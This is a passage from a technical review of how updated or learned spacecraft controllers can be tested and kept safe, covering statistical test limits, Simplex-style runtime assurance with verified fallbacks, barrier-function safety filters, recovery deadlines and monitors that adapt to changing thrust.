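where $m$ is the number of images per pass and $\rho$ the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 194 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.5 per cent. This is only a rough guide for rare failures, because a test without failures provides no way to measure their correlation.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stress that their bound requires independent samples from the conditions in which the network will work, which rules out choosing test cases by a rule of thumb. A set of difficult images is useful for finding faults, but the network's error rate on that set does not apply to ordinary images. The test set also needs the same mix of conditions that the network will meet in use. A network that is right on every cloudy image and wrong on a third of the clear ones has an error rate of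 5 per cent when 85 per cent of the images are cloudy, and 17 per cent when half are.

Wrong labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about once in 20 trials, while a model that repeats the errors in the labels will appear perfect. Adding the share of wrong labels to the upper limit on the estimated failure rate allows for this safely, so a limit of 22 per cent becomes 27. No number of trials can then show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 unless fewer than 1 in 1,000 labels are wrong.

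Weather data supplied 16 of SpIRIT's 20 test labels, and a single wrong label among the three clear images would change the result. If the image that the updated network got wrong was actually cloudy, the network was right on all 20. If one of the other two was cloudy, it was right on 18 and recognised only one of two clear images. Choosing training images by their disagreement with the weather data adds to the risk, because wrong weather labels also produce large disagreements.

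A spacecraft that makes its own labels has a more serious version of this problem. In *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations*, Park and D'Amico (2023) propose training a network that estimates another spacecraft's position and orientation from images. The labels come from a Kalman filter that uses the network's estimates as measurements. The filter tracks the target's motion over time, so it can correct scattered errors, but a steady error in the network could pass through the filter into the labels. Testing the network against the same filter might not reveal that error, so this test too needs a measurement from a different sensor.

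Repeated testing on the same cases weakens the evidence even when every label is correct. Suppose the spacecraft accepts any candidate that makes at most one error in 20 trials. A candidate with a true error rate of 20 per cent passes about 7 per cent of the time. If the spacecraft tries ten such candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 51 per cent. Using the failed cases to retrain the next candidate makes this worse, because the candidate can fit those cases without improving on new ones.

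Engineers can allow for ten candidates by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion by ten, so that each candidate must pass at 99.5 per cent confidence. One error in 20 cases then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 32 per cent instead of 22, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,300 trials without failure instead of 3,000. The spacecraft could also reserve a fresh set of cases for each candidate, but it would have to stop accepting updates on this basis when the sets ran out.

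## Running an updated controller beside a verified fallback

A spacecraft without time for thousands of test manoeuvres can still use a new controller if a simpler one is ready to take over. Runtime assurance lets the updated controller fly the craft only while a fallback controller, verified before launch, could still keep it safe. A monitor checks each command as it comes, so the safety argument does not depend on how the updated controller works or what it has learned. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when the updated controller changes.

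This method has already saved a pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller, and the automatic roll and pull-up was the fallback. On a spacecraft, an updated network would take the pilot's place.

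### One decision, step by step

Most designs go back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed. At each time step:

1. The updated controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If the fallback could keep the craft safe from that state, the craft carries out the command.
4. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the condition formally. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the craft carries out command $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the fallback's command, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set for which

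$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset.$$

Let $R$ be a region that contains no unsafe states and that the craft never leaves under the fallback, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that command $a$ leads to from state $s$. The fallback must take over whenever the updated controller proposes a command for which $f(s,a) \notin R$. If the craft starts in $R$ and the monitor blocks every such command, the craft stays safe however bad the updated controller is.

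The craft in the earlier example has a thruster that may deliver as little as 60 per cent of its rated force. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, at 0.012 metres per second squared or more. When the craft is moving at 0.5 metres per second, its state is therefore recoverable if the obstacle is at least 10.42 metres away. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the updated controller always proposes to coast. At 11 metres, coasting would bring the craft to 10.5 metres, so the monitor allows it. At 10.5 metres, coasting would bring it to 10 metres, which is inside the 10.42-metre limit, so the fallback brakes instead. One second later, the craft is just over 10 metres away and needs 9.92 metres to stop.

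A region calculated for a stronger thruster than the craft now has would make the fallback take over too late.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to do the check. If the model is deterministic, the monitor can simulate one step; otherwise, it can calculate every state the craft might reach in one step. The third method, which takes the least computation, is to shrink the recoverable region by the farthest the craft can move in one step and switch to the fallback as soon as the craft leaves the smaller region.

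### Finding the recoverable region

The stopping formula describes the recoverable region exactly, but few real spacecraft have one so simple. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state. The state is recoverable if the fallback reaches a small set of states already known to be safe without breaking any rule on the way.

For a spacecraft near a target in a circular orbit, that small set can consist of the fuel-free elliptical paths described earlier. Such a path might pass 500 metres above and below the target and a kilometre ahead and behind. The fallback still needs thrust to reach the ellipse, but after that, avoiding the target no longer depends on thruster strength.

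Simulation is easier to keep current when a spacecraft updates its own model. If the thruster weakens, the monitor only needs the new thrust value in its simulation, whereas a stored region would have to be recalculated. However, errors in the model and the measurements grow along the simulated path, so a long rescue is harder to predict than a short one. A larger set of known safe states shortens the path but requires more work before launch.

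### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching can be abrupt. If the craft hovers near the edge of the recoverable region, control may pass back and forth many times, which wears out valves and other hardware. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the command safe:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0.$$

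Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the updated controller's proposed command and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the craft carries out. The function $h$ is a barrier function, defined here to be positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The condition allows $h$ to fall, but limits it to a slower rate as it approaches zero.

For the craft near the obstacle, let $h$ be the highest speed from which it could still stop, minus its actual speed. At 15 metres the highest safe speed is 0.6 metres per second, so a craft moving at 0.5 has a margin of 0.1. Coasting would reduce that margin by 0.01 metres per second every second. With $\alpha = 0.05$ per second, the filter lets the margin shrink by only 0.005 metres per second every second, so it adds braking of 0.005 metres per second squared. If the updated controller already brakes at least that hard, the filter changes nothing.

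The filter first intervenes at about 19 metres, while the switching monitor acts only at about 10.5 metres and then brakes fully. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. The filter also relies more on the thrust estimate, because to guarantee 0.005 from a thruster that may be at 60 per cent, it has to request 0.0083, whereas the fallback opens the thruster fully.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* tested switching and filtering in 2021, each with a safe region calculated in advance and with one found by simulation. All four combinations kept a simulated docking safe in real time. The paper recommends a precalculated region where engineers can find one, and switching where the computer is slow.

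### What filters did in spacecraft simulations

McQuinn and colleagues also tested their attitude filter on a small satellite with a deliberately aggressive controller. Without the filter, the satellite turned too fast within seconds, and after about 400 seconds its battery fell below the 1-kilojoule minimum and never recovered. With the filter, the satellite met every requirement for the full 2,000 seconds except the antenna rule, which the filter was allowed to relax.

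That comparison used a single starting state. In the 5,000 runs from random starting states, 98.32 per cent of which met the requirements, no controller was proposing commands. These runs therefore tested whether the filter could keep the satellite safe on its own, not whether it could do so while a badly updated controller was proposing commands. In 40 of the 84 failures, a reaction wheel exceeded its speed limit, and failures were more common when the wheels started near that limit.

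When the filter could not find a command that met its conditions, the simulation sent the original command to the satellite unchanged. If an untrusted update had produced that command, the satellite would be unprotected when it most needed protection. A separate fallback would at least provide a tested command.

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) tested a method for protecting a simulated Earth-observing satellite that switches between modes of operation. The method learned a simplified model of the satellite, then blocked choices of mode that could lead to failure. In 1,000 trajectories without this protection, the satellite always failed well before completing ten orbits, usually because it ran out of power. With it, every trajectory stayed safe. The method could guarantee safety from 59.6 per cent of the states in its model, and for 20.4 per cent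 it found no choice of mode that it could verify. Because the unprotected controller always failed, the experiment was a good test of whether the method can prevent failures, but it gives little evidence of how often the method would interrupt a competent controller.

Training can reduce such interruptions. In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) trained a network to copy a slower planner and included the filter's safety condition in the training. The network performed about as well as the planner in simulated close approaches and needed much less computing. With the filter attached, it ran in real time on an ordinary commercial processor.

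Several filters can also work in sequence. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, another 2026 study, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues simulated a craft with a robot arm grasping a tumbling target. Separate filters corrected the craft's path, its orientation and the arm, and each accounted for the earlier corrections. This keeps each calculation small, and the simulated captures remained safe at various tumbling rates.

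### A network that learns while the fallback flies

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that proposed one bad command was switched off until a person turned it back on. Phan and colleagues introduced a way to retrain the controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control. In their Neural Simplex Architecture, the retrained network later regains control.

During that time the network runs in shadow mode. At each step it proposes a command, and a simulator calculates the state that command would have produced. If the fallback could not have recovered from that state, the proposal receives a large penalty. Otherwise, it receives a reward based on how well it serves the task. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights. The plant follows only the fallback's commands, so the network can make dangerous proposals without causing harm.

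One objection to shadow mode is that it cannot show where a rejected command would have led. The simulator can also predict this, but only one step ahead and only as accurately as it models the plant.

Phan and colleagues set a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for switching to the fallback. If both switches happened at the same boundary, the fallback might have to take over again at the next step. In one version, the software simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if the fallback would not have to intervene. In another, the controlled system must first move well inside the recoverable region. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor still checks every command after the network regains control.

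They tested the second version on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover moved at up to 0.8 metres per second and could brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. At full speed, it needed 41 centimetres of clear space to stop, including safety margins. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 81 centimetres away.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for 70,974 time steps in total. The network received one update at each of these steps. Phan and colleagues then tested different versions of the network, without retraining, from the same 1,000 starting states.

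| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The network became much safer and also better at its task. Another 3 million steps of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover met. But the final network proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed the fallback.

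The improvement was uneven. After 20,000 updates, the network's average reward was lower than before retraining, and it ran out of time more often. The full 71,000 updates took about two hours of simulated driving under the fallback, spread over hundreds of runs. A spacecraft that had one fault during one approach would have far less data to learn from.

In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms. When a controller proposed an unrecoverable command, they either replaced the command and trained on the replacement, or penalised the original proposal. With both algorithms, controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. A network that learns behind a safety filter should therefore learn from its own rejected commands, because training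 on the corrected ones doesn't teach it which of its proposals were unsafe.

Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can only switch the pump off, since it cannot remove insulin already delivered. They deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the remaining 9,600.

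These results assume that the software has the full state of the plant and can predict the next state. If the simulator overstates a spacecraft's thrust, the network will learn to brake too late, and a monitor with the same error will accept the late braking. Other versions of Simplex address part of this problem. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), L1-Simplex uses a fallback that estimates and compensates for limited errors in a linear model. RSimplex extends this to nonlinear errors, and Net-Simplex allows for communication delays.

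### Checking the fallback's plan during the flight

It can be hard to prove in advance that a fallback is safe, especially if it plans its own route or uses a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need this proof. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands, and the monitor checks that sequence before the plant relies on it.

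Each step works as follows:

1. The updated controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of commands that should bring the craft to safety afterwards.
3. The monitor checks whether the combined sequence keeps the craft safe permanently.
4. If it does, this sequence replaces the one in memory. If it doesn't, or if the check takes too long, the old sequence stays.
5. The craft carries out the first command in memory and keeps the rest.

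Suppose the craft is 11 metres from the obstacle, approaching at 0.5 metres per second. The updated controller proposes to coast for one second, and the fallback adds full braking for 42 seconds followed by no thrust. The monitor finds that the craft would stop or move away in time at any thrust from 60 to 100 per cent, so it accepts the sequence. The craft coasts for a second and keeps the braking commands in memory. If the next proposal is unsafe, or the fallback software crashes, the craft starts braking.

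Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe sequence and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. Under these conditions, the craft always has a safe sequence in memory, because only another safe sequence can replace it. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are wrong at the same time.

A monitor that rejected everything would also be safe, so a second theorem covers transparency. It shows that the updated controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

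The final command in a sequence has to keep the craft safe indefinitely. In empty space, switching the thrusters off is enough if the craft is at rest or moving away from the obstacle. Near an asteroid, gravity could pull the craft back, so the sequence might have to end in a stable orbit or on a path that escapes the asteroid's gravity.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. For the fallback, they adapted neural networks from a two-aircraft collision-avoidance system to work with larger groups. The aircraft had to stay at least 457 metres (1,500 feet) apart.

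| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 m | 488 m |
| 4 | 1,628 m | 488 m |
| 15 | Collision | 457 m |

In the four-aircraft case, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed their routes only as much as the rule required. With 15 aircraft, the closest pair cleared the limit by about 15 centimetres. The simulation had no wind, so real aircraft would need a larger margin, although the limit itself was three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

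In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle. The monitor used the stored sequence ten times, and all the robots reached their targets without colliding.

This design requires computing during the flight. For seven robots, a calculation that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. In the aircraft example, the laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating 15 aircraft for a minute, one after another, would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the software made a new decision every two seconds. If it missed a deadline, the aircraft would keep following their stored commands, which would not make the group unsafe.

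The monitor also needs an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because ordinary control proofs require it too. It is a stronger assumption for a spacecraft that is updating its model because the old one was wrong.

### Several fallbacks and faster recovery

Newer designs are meant to enlarge the recoverable region without slowing the computer down. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives a simulated vehicle several fallbacks. Engineers analyse each one beforehand, and the software uses the results to build a safe region for the current situation. The calculation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest case, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds. A flight computer would have to allow for the slowest case.

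Engineers can also require the fallback to recover within a set time. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), fallbacks for a pendulum worked with deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but with a deadline of 1 second they could recover from too few states to be useful.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) confines verification to the recovery mode. The main controller can operate freely, even at the limits of performance, as long as a certified switch to recovery remains available. Only the recovery requires an accurate model, which could be easier to obtain for a damaged spacecraft than a model of everything the updated controller might do.

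The Simplex pattern can also protect decisions above the level of thruster commands. *GURU* (2026) applies it to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and mission operations. A rules engine decides whether to accept an agent's proposal or use the result of a verified program.

### A safe-hold that prevented recovery

A fallback can do harm by taking over unnecessarily. The F-16 system's requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. During its development, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. A distant spacecraft has no pilot to switch the fallback off, and the mission may end if the fallback stays in control.

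Shojaei found this problem in June 2026 while testing AMPLE-GNC, a simulated guidance and control system for deep-space missions. Its controller infers hidden actuator faults from the craft's recent behaviour and adapts its commands. A separate monitor can put the craft into safe-hold, a mode that overrides the controller.

In one version the safe-hold latched, staying on once triggered, and suppressed a controller that could have recovered. This might happen with a reversed reaction wheel. The controller's first commands turn the craft the wrong way, and the growing error reveals the fault. A monitor that triggers safe-hold because of this error stops the controller just as the controller is getting the data it needs to adapt.

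The controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of reversed actuators and 94.4 per cent of changes in actuator strength within its training range. A retrained version recovered from between 57 and 67 per cent of faults outside that range. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from only 55 per cent of the changes in strength.

The controller does not always recover, so giving it unlimited time to do so would be dangerous. Shojaei set a deadline based on earlier recovery times and made the monitor account for the controller's ongoing adaptation. With these changes, the controller stayed in control 94.5 per cent of the time, and the monitor still detected failures to recover.

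The system also includes a small language model (360 million parameters) that translates spoken-style instructions into a formal planning language. A fixed grammar guarantees that the output is well formed, but not that it matches the meaning of the instruction. On new phrasings, the model produced exactly the right translation 38 per cent of the time, or 48 per cent after training on more varied wording. Another program checks the output for broken constraints.

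Machine checking covered only a small part of the system. The monitor enforces nine rules written in temporal logic and predicts whether the craft is about to break them. Kind 2, a model checker that examines every state a software model can reach, confirmed that these predictions were sound. It did not prove that the controller recovers or that the language model understands its instructions. The recovery rates come from simulation, and the guarantee on the deadline is statistical.

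### Choosing the recovery deadline

The deadline is set using split-conformal calibration, which calculates a limit from past results without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. "Split" means that these results are separate from the data used to train the controller.

Suppose engineers have recorded 99 successful recoveries and will accept a 5 per cent chance of interrupting the next one. They sort the recovery times from shortest to longest and use the 95th as the deadline. In general, with $n$ recoveries and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the position in the list is

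$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives this as the standard rule. Here it is $0.95 \times 100 = 95$.

The rule works because, if the next recovery comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 times. It has a 5 per cent chance of falling in one of the last five places and so taking longer than the 95th. The assumption of same conditions fails if the new fault is of a different kind. The method needs at least 19 recoveries to support a 5 per cent miss rate, and with exactly 19 the deadline is the longest of them.

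The 5 per cent miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 recoveries the engineers might have recorded. Their own set may contain mostly quick recoveries, which would make the deadline too short. With 95 per cent confidence, the true miss rate for a particular set is at most about 9 per cent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* uses a stricter rule that applies to the particular set. That rule needs at least 600 recoveries to keep the miss rate at 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 recoveries, the deadline would be the 989th shortest time.

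A "miss" here means stopping a controller that would have recovered. The calibration doesn't limit the damage that could occur before the deadline, so the craft must also remain recoverable while it waits. Suppose the deadline is 80 seconds and the craft uses 15 watts. As in the earlier battery example, it may need 2.35 kilojoules to turn its solar panel back towards the Sun safely. With 4 kilojoules in the battery, it can wait 110 seconds, so the controller can run for the full 80 seconds. With 3 kilojoules, the fallback has to take over after only 43 seconds, even if the controller might have recovered a little later.

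The fallback must also work despite the fault that triggered it. A safe-hold that uses an ordinary controller would push a craft with a reversed actuator the wrong way, and in Shojaei's tests such a controller never recovered. The adaptive controller failed on at least a third of the faults beyond the training range, so a safe-hold there would need another way to steady the craft, such as a second set of actuators.

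## Keeping the guarantee valid when conditions keep changing

The monitor that decides when a fallback must take over also relies on a model, and that model can go out of date. In the stopping example, a monitor that assumes full thrust lets the updated controller coast at 0.5 metres per second until the obstacle is 6.25 metres away. If the thruster has weakened to 60 per cent of full thrust, the fallback needs 10.42 metres to stop. It brakes as hard as it can but starts 4.17 metres too late, and the craft hits the obstacle at 0.32 metres per second.

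Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, simulated an engine failure in a vehicle that had to avoid another. Both vehicles were moving at 0.75 metres per second, and the failure halved the first vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. With the safe region calculated for the healthy engine, the vehicle kept heading for its destination, turned away too late and collided. With a region that depended on the turning rate, it began evading at once. It was already in an unsafe state when the engine failed, though, and it narrowly escaped only because the engine recovered in time.

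Borquez and colleagues calculated the regions beforehand by treating the turning rate as an extra state variable that stays constant. They trained a neural network to approximate the whole family of regions, which took 75 minutes on a graphics card. In flight, the software only has to evaluate the network for the current turning rate. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022) describes a method that instead shrinks a stored region on board, using an upper limit on how much control the craft has lost. Both methods need a separate estimate of how much control remains.

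If the monitor's model is corrected in flight, safety also depends on that update being correct. If the craft estimates 80 per cent thrust when it has only 60, the controller will brake too late and the monitor will allow it. A second monitor could check the estimate, but it would need its own model of the thruster, which could also be wrong. To avoid an endless chain of monitors, engineers need to base the guarantee on something that either never changes in flight or changes only in a safe direction.

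### Three ways to end the regress

The monitor can always assume the worst physical limits, such as the weakest thruster that engineers consider possible. It then needs no updates, but the craft has to fly cautiously even when its thruster is healthy. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) shrinks the safe set according to the largest possible error in the model's parameters, so a wide range of possible values leaves little room to operate. In the *LBA-CBF* simulations (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026), a quadrotor with a worst-case filter never hit an obstacle in 26 runs, but it also never reached its goal because it climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and stayed out. That filter adjusted only the total thrust, so one that could also tilt the aircraft might have done better.

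Engineers can put the stopping formula, the lowest permitted thrust value and the rules for accepting updates in a small protected core, stored in memory that no update can change. The core should also have a distance sensor that the learning software does not calibrate. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division, based on the Simplex architecture, for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. This design requires extra hardware, and the core cannot correct its own mistakes. For example, if thrust falls to 55 per cent, a core built for 60 per cent or more will still use 60 in the stopping formula.

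One approach lets the spacecraft tighten its own safety limits but requires approval from Earth to loosen them. When Mars is farthest from Earth, approval for a spacecraft there takes at least 45 minutes plus review time. Under the stricter limits, the spacecraft can usually wait safely, although it may miss a flyby or use more fuel.

It isn't always obvious which changes are stricter. A lower thrust estimate makes the craft brake earlier, but the craft may then underestimate the effect of a burn towards the obstacle. It therefore needs two bounds on thrust, a lower one that it is allowed to reduce and an upper one that it is allowed to raise. Under this rule, the craft can add possible models to its list by itself but cannot delete any, because deleting a model allows it to brake later.

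Random errors also lower the thrust estimate over time if the craft keeps the lowest one so far. Suppose the true thrust is 80 per cent and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The lowest estimate is typically about 75 per cent after 100 estimates and about 73.5 after 1,000. By then, the calculated stopping distance at 0.5 metres per second has risen only slightly, from 7.81 to 8.5 metres. But one faulty reading of 30 per cent would raise it to 20.8 metres until controllers on Earth replied.

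These methods work well together. A protected core can store the worst-case limits and also enforce the rule against loosening.

### A safety monitor learned from data

Some systems are too complicated for engineers to write down the equations a monitor needs. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, the 2024 study of a simulated Earth-observing satellite, learned the monitor from data instead. Each minute, the satellite chose one of 35 modes: pointing at the Sun, sending data, slowing its reaction wheels, or photographing one of 32 targets. The researchers generated 125,000 data points for each mode with Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator, or about 4.4 million in total. They built the monitor in three steps:

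1. They trained a model to predict how six quantities change in one minute, with a limit on the prediction error. The quantities were power, reaction-wheel speed, three rates of rotation and the pointing error relative to the Sun.
2. They divided the possible values into 51,450 cells. For each cell and mode, they calculated the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other cell.
3. They assumed the worst probabilities within those limits and removed each mode whose risk of an unsafe state within two minutes was 5 per cent or more. If no mode passed, they kept the safest one.

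A state was unsafe if power fell below 20 per cent or the wheel speed exceeded a set limit.

The mathematics requires independent samples from the system that the monitor will protect, and a firm limit on random disturbances. It also assumes that the unknown dynamics are smooth and that a mathematical measure of their size stays below a known limit, which engineers have to supply without knowing the dynamics themselves.

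In the 1,000 runs of up to ten low orbits mentioned earlier, the satellites chose their modes at random. Every run failed without the monitor, and none failed with it. At 95 per cent confidence, no failures in 1,000 runs means a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent under the simulated conditions.

The formal guarantee is much weaker, because it covers only two minutes. Ten low orbits take about 15 hours, or 450 two-minute periods, and an independent 5 per cent risk of failure in each would make at least one failure almost certain. The good result over ten orbits is therefore experimental evidence and does not follow from the theorem. When the researchers required safety for all time, their algorithm could not guarantee that any mode was safe in any cell. They suspect that the six quantities leave out too much information, such as the direction the wheels spin.

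This monitor would be hard to update in orbit. If the battery loses capacity, the old data describe a satellite with a healthier battery. At one sample per minute, collecting 125,000 new samples would take 87 days for one mode and more than eight years for all 35. Calculating the transition probabilities took another 17 hours on a desktop computer.

*Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) plans operations for the GRACE-FO mission using a model that includes uncertainty in the environment and the spacecraft's motion. Its numerical experiments gave probabilistic safety guarantees over a fixed planning period. Planning for the worst probabilities within a range still seems rare for learned spacecraft controllers. Lu and colleagues found no explicit example among the application studies they selected, and none that used a Bayes-adaptive model,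 which treats unknown dynamics as something to learn during operation.

### When the craft has discarded the right model

Fulton and Platzer's elimination algorithm keeps a craft safe only if one model on its list stays accurate throughout. If the thruster wears out, the model that is accurate today may be one the craft correctly deleted last week.

Set-membership estimation, one of the options in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025), has the same problem. The convergence proof in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* applies only to constant parameters, and AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that the range of possible parameter values does not expand again when the dynamics change.

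Later measurements can even seem to confirm the wrong range. In the earlier example, disturbances could change the observed loss of speed by up to 0.002 metres per second in each second of braking, and two measurements had narrowed the thrust to between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent. Suppose the thruster then weakens to 70 per cent and slows the craft by 0.014 metres per second in the next second. Allowing for disturbances, that reading fits any thrust from 60 to 80 per cent. Combining this with the old range gives 77.5 to 80 per cent, which is narrower but still excludes the true thrust. The craft therefore starts braking 8.06 metres from the obstacle when it needs 8.93 metres, and hits it at 0.16 metres per second.

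A reading below 0.0135 would have contradicted the old range and revealed the change, but the craft might not get one before it has to brake.

### Widening the range as data get older

The repair is to trust each measurement less as it ages. Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, assume that engineers know the fastest rate at which the unknown quantity can change. For a single number such as thrust, their rule amounts to

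$$\Theta_t = \Omega \cap \bigcap_{q \le t} \big[\,l_q - r(t-q),\; h_q + r(t-q)\,\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the full range engineers consider possible, $l_q$ and $h_q$ are the lowest and highest values that fit the measurement at time $q$, and $r$ is the maximum rate of change. Bujarbaruah and colleagues prove that the resulting range always contains the true value if $\Omega$, $r$ and the limit on disturbances are correct. They study linear systems with an unknown, changing push added to the motion. They note that engineers can treat uncertainty in other parameters as such a push if they can bound its effect.

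Suppose the craft's thrust is known to be between 70 and 80 per cent and can drift by up to 2 percentage points per hour.

| Time without new data | Possible thrust | Stopping distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 70 to 80% | 8.93 m |
| 1 hour | 68 to 82% | 9.19 m |
| 5 hours | 60 to 90% | 10.42 m |
| 10 hours | 50 to 100% | 12.50 m |

If engineers are sure that thrust cannot fall below 60 per cent, the stopping distance stays at 10.42 metres after five hours. A new measurement can narrow the range again. For example, a reading after five hours that is consistent with thrust of 66 to 84 per cent would reduce the distance to 9.47 metres.

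Each measurement adds two limits to the calculation, so the list of limits would grow throughout the mission. The craft can safely delete old measurements, because this can only widen the calculated range. If thrust must lie between 60 and 100 per cent, the original reading of 70 to 80 per cent adds no information after ten hours.

The earlier proof that a controller can always find another safe plan required the set of possible values never to grow, but here the range can widen. Bujarbaruah and colleagues account for this by including future drift in the plan. Their controller predicts how wide the range could become at each later step and assumes the full range $\Omega$ at the end. When the craft reaches one of those steps, its actual range lies inside the predicted one, so the old plan still works.

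The maximum rate is the weakest assumption. A thruster may wear by 2 points an hour for months, then lose 20 points at once when a valve sticks. To be safe against such a sudden loss at every moment, the craft would have to go back to the worst-case limit. Otherwise it has to detect sudden faults, and if detection takes 10 seconds, a craft moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 metres in that time. It also cannot detect a weak thruster while coasting.

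### Judging models only on recent data

AL-Sunni and colleagues avoid the need for a maximum rate by never deleting a model permanently. At each step, their software:

1. predicts the latest change in the vehicle's state with every stored model;
2. adds up each model's prediction errors over a short recent period;
3. keeps every model whose total is within a set tolerance of the best;
4. makes the smallest correction to the proposed command that satisfies the safety condition under all the models it has kept.

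A model that fitted badly a minute ago can therefore return as soon as it fits the recent data. The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend through five gates. The wind reversed three times without warning, and an unknown load made the aircraft 30 per cent heavier. The software scored 11,341 models on the last tenth of a second of data.

| Safety filter | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
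|---|---|---|
| Knew the true conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Scored models on recent data | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, with a shrinking safety margin | 88% | 100% |
| Adaptive, two other designs | 62% and 69% | 100% and 92% |
| Worst case | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its models included the extra weight and those of the adaptive filters did not. Every collision involving an adaptive filter happened after the filter found no command that met its conditions and the software applied the original command. The attitude filter that McQuinn and colleagues simulated also applied the original command in that situation. In real flights past an obstacle in a fan's wind, a small quadrotor kept its safe distance in all eight flights with the new method, but came too close in six of eight with a fixed model.

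The safety theorem requires that, at every step, the stored models include one that does not overestimate safety, and that the tolerance be large enough to keep that model. The filter must also find a permitted command, and the change in conditions must not itself make the current state unsafe. The software cannot calculate the right tolerance in flight, so the researchers chose it by experiment. On randomly altered courses, increasing the tolerance from zero to the largest value tested raised the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

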